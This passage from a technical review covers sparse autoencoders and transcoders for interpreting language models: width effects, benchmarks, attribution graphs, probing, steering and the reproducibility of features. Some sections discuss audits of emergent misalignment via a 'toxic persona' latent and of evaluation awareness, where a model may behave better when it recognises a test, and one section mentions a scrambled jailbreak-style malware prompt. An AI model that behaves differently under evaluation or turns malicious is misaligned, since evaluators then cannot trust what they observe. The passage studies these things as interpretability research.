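Tian and colleagues then compared 29 *Gemma Scope* SAEs for the same layer. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. Sensitivity was higher when more latents were active per token. Both trends remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire.

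The decline with width also appeared in all seven SAE designs tested on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of up to 65,000 latents. These designs included the Matryoshka SAE, whose nesting greatly reduces absorption on the spelling task, so absorption is probably not the only cause of the decline.

These tests cover only common latents, those that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, or about once in 133,000. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, near the frequency threshold for a dictionary with a million live latents, would fire about twice in that sample and be excluded. The tests therefore leave out most of the rare concepts that justify a wider dictionary.

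The researchers also excluded latents that often stopped firing on shortened passages. Together, the two filters removed 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. The excluded latents could have higher or lower average sensitivity than the rest, so the difference between widths may partly reflect which latents the filters removed.

### What SAEBench shows about width

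In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested more measures at once. They trained seven SAE designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their automated interpretability test is similar to detection and follows *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a later paper from EleutherAI. The table gives the clearest results for width.

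| Measure | What it tests | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | whether the model still predicts text well with the reconstruction | generally better in every design |
| Automated interpretability | whether a description predicts which passages activate a latent | generally better in every design |
| Sparse probing | whether one latent, or a few, identify a labelled concept | little difference |
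| Absorption | whether first-letter latents have holes | worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier | worse in most designs, generally better for Matryoshka |

The other three measures also involve changing latents. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact. RAVEL tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. The unlearning test suppresses latents related to biology and checks whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps its other knowledge.

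The improvement in automated interpretability is compatible with the decline in sensitivity. The interpretability test compares passages that activate a latent with random ones, so missing a third of the cases it should activate on barely lowers a general latent's score. A narrower latent may even be easier to describe.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting is why concepts become harder to isolate. Wider dictionaries still did worse on unwanted cues when the researchers varied the number of latents they switched off. This counts against a simpler explanation they considered, that switching off 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary.

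Undertraining could be another factor, because every SAE saw the same 500 million tokens, or about 122,000 per latent in the smallest dictionaries and 7,600 in the largest. It is less likely to be the main cause, because SAEs with 16,000 latents had made most of their progress on many measures by 50 million tokens. However, the researchers warn that larger dictionaries may benefit from more data.

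Reconstruction quality did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but scored best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values. The original ReLU design scored worst on loss recovered, but its widest SAEs were the best at identifying a concept with a single latent when L0 was above 200.

No single L0 was best either. Low values often made latents easier to describe, but higher values reduced absorption and improved RAVEL scores. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

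### Describing a latent from its weights

Some latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one in a small Pythia model that fired on unrelated function words and punctuation but raised the probability of "she", "her" and similar words. Its role was clear from the tokens it promoted, but not from the examples that activated it most strongly.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe latents without running any text through the model. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to score every token the latent could promote. They also multiply its encoder direction by the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens entering the model) to find which tokens tend to activate the latent.

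They count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. For example, a latent that promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" passes. An average of 24% of latents per layer passed the output version of this test in Gemma 2 2B, and 26% did in Gemma 2 9B. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again near the end.

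The two tests gave different results on Llama 3.1 8B, which uses different matrices for input and output. Latents in early layers tended to match input tokens, and those in late layers tended to promote output tokens.

Liu and Deng switched latents off in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to check their effects. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and test, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic one did. They also identified latents that steer attention in the next layer, a role that readers cannot detect from passages.

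The paper argues that descriptions based on top activations summarise the text on which a latent activates but cannot specify what changes in the model when it is active. Its results support this for the latents tested. They don't show that such descriptions are usually wrong, because the language model that checked the labels judged lists of tokens, not descriptions of passages. A latent that fails this test may still be interpretable. For example, a latent for code errors could have a clear meaning without promoting ten similar words.

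### Whether larger subject models have less readable latents

The evidence on dictionary width is fairly consistent, at least for small open models. There is much weaker evidence on the size of the subject model, because the available comparisons change several things at once.

Two studies suggest that latents are harder to interpret in larger models. Gao and colleagues had more trouble finding single meanings for latents in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small. However, the dictionaries also differed in width and training, and they doubted that 64-token passages were long enough to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. EleutherAI's descriptions also scored worse for latents from Llama 3 8B than for those from GPT-2. EleutherAI suggested that the Llama dictionary might be too narrow for the model's activations, or that Llama's latents might need more complicated descriptions.

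The shares of latents that pass Liu and Deng's three criteria are nearly equal for the two Gemma models. But they set the pass marks separately for each model, so that exactly half the latents at one chosen layer pass each criterion. The overall shares therefore cannot show whether one model's latents are more interpretable.

Some tests also don't work properly on small models. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs removed unwanted cues better than other designs in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to be informative. A score could therefore change with model size even if the SAEs were equally good.

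A cleaner experiment would use one family of models, match the SAEs on sparsity, training data and width relative to the activation dimension, and score both precision and sensitivity. It would also need to account for the choice of judge. EleutherAI found that larger language models wrote better descriptions, and that the judge's size affected the scores even when the descriptions were identical. If a larger subject model has more abstract latents, a fixed judge may score them lower because it can't interpret them accurately.

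## Whether the features account for what the model does

A description of a latent is faithful if changing the latent changes the model's later computation in the way the description predicts. An account of a whole computation is faithful if the model reaches its output through the steps in the account. Both are causal claims, so researchers test them by intervening on the model while it runs.

### Switching latents off and turning them up

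Ablation sets a latent's strength to zero, and steering sets it to some other chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. They encode the activation $x$, record the SAE's error $e = x-\hat{x}$, change the strength of latent $i$ from $z_i$ to $\alpha$, decode the result and add the error back:

$$x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i + e = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

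The reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original activation shifted along one decoder direction $d_i$. This kind of intervention works equally well whether the SAE explains 95% or 50% of the variance, so its success is not evidence that the dictionary is complete.

Ablating a latent tests whether the output depends on the latent's contribution at its natural strength. If the output doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may represent the same information in another latent or recompute it in a later layer. A change in the output shows that something along the latent's direction matters, but not that the latent's description correctly identifies it. For example, the "short" latent also carried "starts with S", so either could account for the effect of ablating it.

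Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum observed strength, and the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but the test used a strength that never occurs in normal text.

Changing a model's output by steering a latent does not prove that the model normally uses that latent. Suppose later layers respond only to a direction $u$, along which the activation usually has a component of about 10. A latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with $u$, and the latent fires at 2 or less in ordinary text. It then contributes at most 0.2 along $u$, so ablating it changes almost nothing. Steering it to 100 adds about 10 along $u$, which doubles the component and visibly changes the output. Evidence that the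 model normally uses a latent has to come from ablating it or from changing its activation within its natural range.

### Tracing a computation with transcoders

Intervening on one latent does not reveal the intermediate steps that led to the model's answer. To trace those steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced SAEs with transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An SAE describes the activation at one place in the model. The feed-forward block between two such places is nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the block's output from its input as a sparse sum of latents.

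The Anthropic team used a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. These totals cover all layers.

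The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every feed-forward block and keeps the original's attention layers. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy continuations, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. The test is also demanding because errors at early layers feed into all later ones.

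To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They add the missing error back at each layer and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their original values. The output now matches the original exactly, but only because the correction forces it to. In the resulting attribution graph, the corrections appear as error nodes, which affect later nodes but have no inputs and no description. The other nodes are active latents, the tokens of the prompt and the possible output tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

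$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is its linear effect per unit of strength. The edges into a latent add up to its total input. If a latent for Texas receives 4 from latents for Dallas, 1 from latents for "state" and 3 from error nodes, the graph explains five eighths of why it fired.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and then group related latents by hand. Removing the nodes typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by about 20%.

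Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than steering alone, because the researchers could predict from the graph which intermediate step to change and what the new answer would be. *ADAG* (2026) cites a very similar two-step circuit that other researchers found in Llama 3.1 8B, so the mechanism does not seem specific to Anthropic's model.

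For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku separates a path that computes the last digit from paths that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Only the last digit changed in both tests, as expected from the graph, but the rule for the new digit failed in the second.

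### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey's team judged, without a formal criterion, that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic also said in its announcement that the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms may be artifacts of the tools.

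Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error node. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

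The replacement score is lower because the explained fractions multiply along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths, which raises their replacement score. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the layer-by-layer one.

The researchers also compared transcoders of different sizes, and the results differ by measure.

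| Measure | Effect of a larger cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | falls |
| Automated interpretability | improves |
| Next-token agreement with the original | improves |
| Completeness and replacement scores | improve, with diminishing returns |
| Predicted direction of an intervention's effects | about the same, perhaps slightly worse |
| Predicted size of an intervention's effects | worse |
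| Generality of latents that promote a given word | decreases |

The last three rows of the table matter most for faithfulness. For the predictions in the table, the team made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. The researchers suspect that the effect sizes are wrong because the local replacement model freezes the rescaling of activations, which would normally limit a disturbance. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model better but did not predict its response to interventions any better.

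The loss of generality resembles the splitting seen in SAEs. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, although many latents promote the word in particular contexts. Grouping latents by hand gets around this for a single prompt, but different members of the group may be active on another prompt.

The subject model's size may also matter. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 active latents per token. The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder had three times as many latents and used 235 per token, yet its error was 21.7%. The comparison is loose because the two models and training runs differ in many ways, but it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger subject models need wider dictionaries.

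### Where the graphs fail

Some failures come from the unexplained residual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text, as attempts to get past a model's safeguards often are, so this kind of failure is a particular concern for safety work.

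Frozen attention causes another kind of failure. When the model correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model had used attention to select the option and the method takes attention as given. The graphs also show only active latents. In one circuit, latents for known people switch off latents for being unable to answer, so a researcher relying on the graph would miss the suppressed latents.

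A transcoder can even reproduce the model's outputs while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections. Sparsity favours this replacement. Suppose a signal passes from latent A at an early layer to B and then to C. An early cross-layer latent can write to every later layer, so A could supply the outputs of B and C directly, giving the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of three. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

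In the Dallas example, the Texas step is well supported because swapping it changed the answer as predicted. The more direct path from Dallas to Austin could be a real shortcut in the model or could partly reflect the transcoder's bias toward shallow connections.

Interventions do not always settle such cases. Anthropic's procedure holds the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that direct effects on latents before that layer then agree with the graph automatically, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. For single latents, influence in the graph predicted the effect of ablation fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across pairs of latents. But the case studies usually changed whole groups of latents, and Ameisen's team chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The graphs are more reliable as hypotheses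 about the main steps than as detailed maps of the model's connections.

### Detecting a concept that researchers can already name

If latents capture the model's own concepts, they should be useful beyond interpretability research. A classifier built on a few latents might avoid relying on accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by using such classifiers to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

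The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and the jailbreaks in the test set did not appear in training. Other prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capital letters. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

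A linear probe on the layer-20 activations scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents could fit it, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

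Another test showed that the reconstruction itself had lost information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the *Gemma Scope* reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. If the original probe wrongly orders about 1 pair in 1,000 on new prompts, the reconstruction probe wrongly orders about 1 in 20. A test on familiar prompts alone would have missed nearly all of this loss.

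The experiment could not have shown much advantage for SAEs, because the linear probe left almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues also found the result hard to explain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly with a small number of latents. Alternatively, the dictionary may lack the relevant concepts, or may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal. They decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others.

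Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Most of the reported experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and *Gemma Scope* SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly.

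They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the set of five methods would improve performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of training examples, this procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because a classifier sometimes does well on the validation data by luck.

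The researchers then tried conditions that should favour a small set of meaningful latents.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half the labels flipped | no meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Changed test text | eight tasks with translations, altered names or harder examples | often worse than logistic regression |

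One latent that failed on changed text had identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On prompts translated into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit. The latent's low sensitivity led directly to a worse classifier.

Dictionary width made relatively little difference to these classifiers, but SAEs with more active latents did better. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs on a smaller model. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The gap persisted in SAEs with a million latents and across two years of design changes.

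The choice of baseline could reverse the apparent result. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology task, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE classifiers won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the ordinary classifiers still used only the last token. Once they could also combine information from the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

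### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts and for changing what a model writes. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the published descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents. They used a language model to generate 144 training examples per concept for the supervised methods. They then used each method to try to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

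A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a method gets no credit for forcing the concept into nonsensical text.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive. They also did worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Difference-in-means was also among the best methods at detection.

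The benchmark takes its concepts from latent descriptions, so each concept comes with a latent that is supposed to match it. If an automatically written description is wrong, the benchmark steers with the wrong latent and counts the result against the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen's reply focuses on this problem. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For a tag such as "baseball", they looked for a latent that fired on most baseball posts and few others. They then discarded latents with little estimated effect on the output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

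Latents chosen this way came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters, but fell short of prompting. The researchers consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They also found that both low-L0 and high-L0 SAEs could steer well, so unusually sparse latents may not be necessary.

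The reply makes a good case that *AxBench* underestimated the best latents, but it does not show that an SAE can steer towards whatever concept a user requests. *AxBench* starts with a list of concepts and requires a result for each, so a concept without a good latent counts as a failure. Jørgensen and Hansen start with many possible pairs and keep the best, so such a concept is left out. Their selection also needs labelled text, which removes one of the usual advantages of SAEs over supervised methods.

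### Finding something nobody was looking for

The comparisons so far all started from a known concept. Smith and colleagues argue that SAEs are more promising for exploration, where a researcher wants to explain a puzzling behaviour but has no hypothesis and therefore no labels to train a probe on.

In an example from their own project, they were preparing the harmful-request data when they examined the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so its near-perfect score partly reflects cleaning that the SAE had made easier.

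Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent that separated human from AI-written text, but it fired mostly on full stops, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with one. Another latent appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, though its output differed from some of the official labels in a grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on the original labels.

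In both cases, however, the researchers could find the problem without an SAE. When they ran an ordinary classifier for AI-written text over a large body of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. An ordinary classifier for grammar also picked out sentences wrongly labelled grammatical in the dataset. SAEs still had some benefits, though smaller ones than finding a problem no other method could. They were convenient, because websites already list descriptions of their latents, and they can break one difference between datasets into several parts.

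Exploration also requires less of the latents. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that only the harmless prompts contain question marks, they can check by counting the question marks. The SAE's description can be imprecise and its dictionary incomplete, because the final evidence comes from the prompts themselves.

### Audits of commercial models

OpenAI used SAEs in this exploratory way on GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a surprising effect of fine-tuning, in which a model trained to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers looked for SAE latents whose activation strength changed after fine-tuning. Several seemed to represent misaligned characters, and one, which they called the toxic persona latent, controlled the behaviour most strongly. Steering towards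 it produced malicious answers, and steering away from it reduced them in the fine-tuned models.

The model's behaviour provides independent evidence here, because graders could judge the answers without knowing anything about the latent. The change in behaviour showed that the direction has a causal effect. The name "toxic persona" has weaker support, since it depends on how people interpret the texts that activate the latent. Fine-tuning may also have made other changes that the dictionary has no latents for, and the experiment doesn't rule these out.

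Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes using SAEs to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This recognition could make a model behave better in tests than in normal use. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with it, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. Anthropic used both SAE latents and directions computed by contrasting sets of prompts. The second method is a useful check because it doesn't use an SAE, so errors in the SAE's dictionary can't affect it. Neither method establishes that the suppressed directions represent only evaluation awareness, since suppressing them might affect the model's caution in other ways.

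These audits show that SAEs can identify directions with important effects in large commercial models, even though the dictionaries are incomplete. They provide very little evidence about how much the dictionaries miss. If a model has ten internal mechanisms that could cause harm and the dictionary has usable latents for three of them, an audit that finds one of the three will look as successful as it would if the dictionary covered all ten. To estimate the miss rate, auditors would have to plant a range of known behaviours in a model and count how many a team finds with and without the SAE.

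## Features of the model or products of the method

An audit can show that a direction matters to a model's computation without showing that the direction is a unit of that computation. An SAE's latents depend on the subject model's activations, but also on the SAE's sparsity rule, training text and random starting weights. Three findings suggest that many latents are partly products of those choices. Two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, SAEs trained on random networks do well on common tests, and SAEs often miss features planted in artificial data.

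### Training the same SAE twice

The first premise of the argument from reproducibility is that if a latent corresponds to a feature of the subject model, an SAE trained on the same model from different starting weights should find it again. The second is that many latents are not found again. If both premises are true, those latents depend partly on the starting weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether two SAEs that differ only in random seed learn the same latents. They trained both SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they matched latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity.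 They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. That threshold is far above the similarity of about 0.16 that would be typical for the closest of 32,768 random directions in the model's 768 dimensions.

Only 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. These two results differ in both subject model and width, but within Pythia-160M the overlap also fell with wider dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and rose with longer training.

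Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in another SAE, about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight others. The actual share was about 35%, so some latents recur reliably while others hardly ever do.

The unshared latents may still be real features of the model, if it has more features than the dictionary can hold and each run finds a different selection. For this to produce so many latents that appear in only one run, the pool of remaining features would have to be much larger than the dictionary. That is possible, since the latents that fired least often were least likely to recur. Some unshared latents also had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other SAE was unrelated.

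In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence more precisely, using 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they checked whether each of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Relatively few latents fell near the middle. The table compares SAE designs on the same layer.

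| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The original L1 training method produces the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 training led to more overlap in features between training runs, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries reported that over 90% of latents were shared.

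The effect of width is less consistent. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of stable latents fell at all three layers they tested, including from 68% to 51% at layer 18. With wider dictionaries, the stable share rose from 34% to 39% at layer 4 of GPT-2, while the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Wider dictionaries are often less reproducible, but the language model and layer can matter more than the width.

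### What more training data changes

Too little training data could also make latents irreproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the strict matching rule from Paulo and Belrose. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

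| SAE design | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction levelled off much sooner. A ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 99.3% of the model's loss after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after both 25 million and 500 million. That SAE had more than 1,000 active latents per token, which makes reconstruction easy, but Ghosh and colleagues saw reconstruction level off early in sparser designs too.

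The agreement column may overstate how much the small-data SAEs learned independently. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 possible positions, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs began with the same weights. Some latents could then have the same partner only because neither latent in the pair moved far from a common starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about *Gemma Scope*, because Google DeepMind told them that it had used one random seed for every SAE in the collection. Matches between *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for adjacent layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

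Ghosh and colleagues also prove that extra data would make two SAEs agree completely if four conditions hold. The SAEs must minimise the same objective, the sample must represent the full distribution increasingly well, training must approach the best solution for its sample, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents, apart from their order. More data helps the sample represent the distribution, but it cannot make the best solutions share the same latents. When Gerasimov's team increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

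### Wrong latents or another description of the same space

A feature may be real even if another SAE does not learn the same latent for it. Suppose three features lie along perpendicular axes. Another SAE could have a latent along (1, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each axis. By the 0.7 rule, this latent matches none of the features, although it lies in the space they span. It would not distinguish the three features well, but it would still carry information about them.

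Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that many unstable latents are of this kind. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well as those of the first. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one SAE also worked about equally well on others, so these directions occupy a similar region of the space across SAEs.

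This region takes up much of the space. The unstable latents had an effective dimension, a measure of how many directions they spread over, of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so the overlap alone is modest evidence. The classifier's transfer is more convincing.

The researchers also reproduced the effect with artificial data. They created 80 features with generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane, then added eight features together to make each activation. SAEs recovered the generic features almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the SAEs had found roughly the right plane. The researchers could still partly recover the true directions by adding an unstable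 latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error and clustering the results, which gave cluster centres much closer to those directions. This required knowing how many features were in the plane, so it is not yet a method for real models.

The plane in this experiment contained 20 real features, but the SAE described it with latents that were not those features, so the phrase "alternative descriptions" is too reassuring. In other cases there may be no correct set of directions to find, such as when a concept forms a curve that each SAE divides at different points. A researcher can't tell these cases apart by looking at one dictionary.

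The unstable latents in GPT-2 also matter less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of stable latents and groups of unstable ones, and made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable groups still did much more harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction. The word "substring" also appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

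### Attempts to make latents more stable

One way to get reproducible latents is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions most likely to reappear. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its latents were slightly easier to describe and better at identifying known concepts, but slightly worse in two tests that switch latents off. During this training, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

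Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the SAE's geometry so that one run is enough. They noticed that many latents in ordinary SAEs have an encoder direction almost perpendicular to their decoder direction, and that these latents tend to be less interpretable and less likely to recur. Their method forces the dot product of the two directions to equal 1. For a trainable vector $a_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, the encoder direction is

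$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1-a_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i$$

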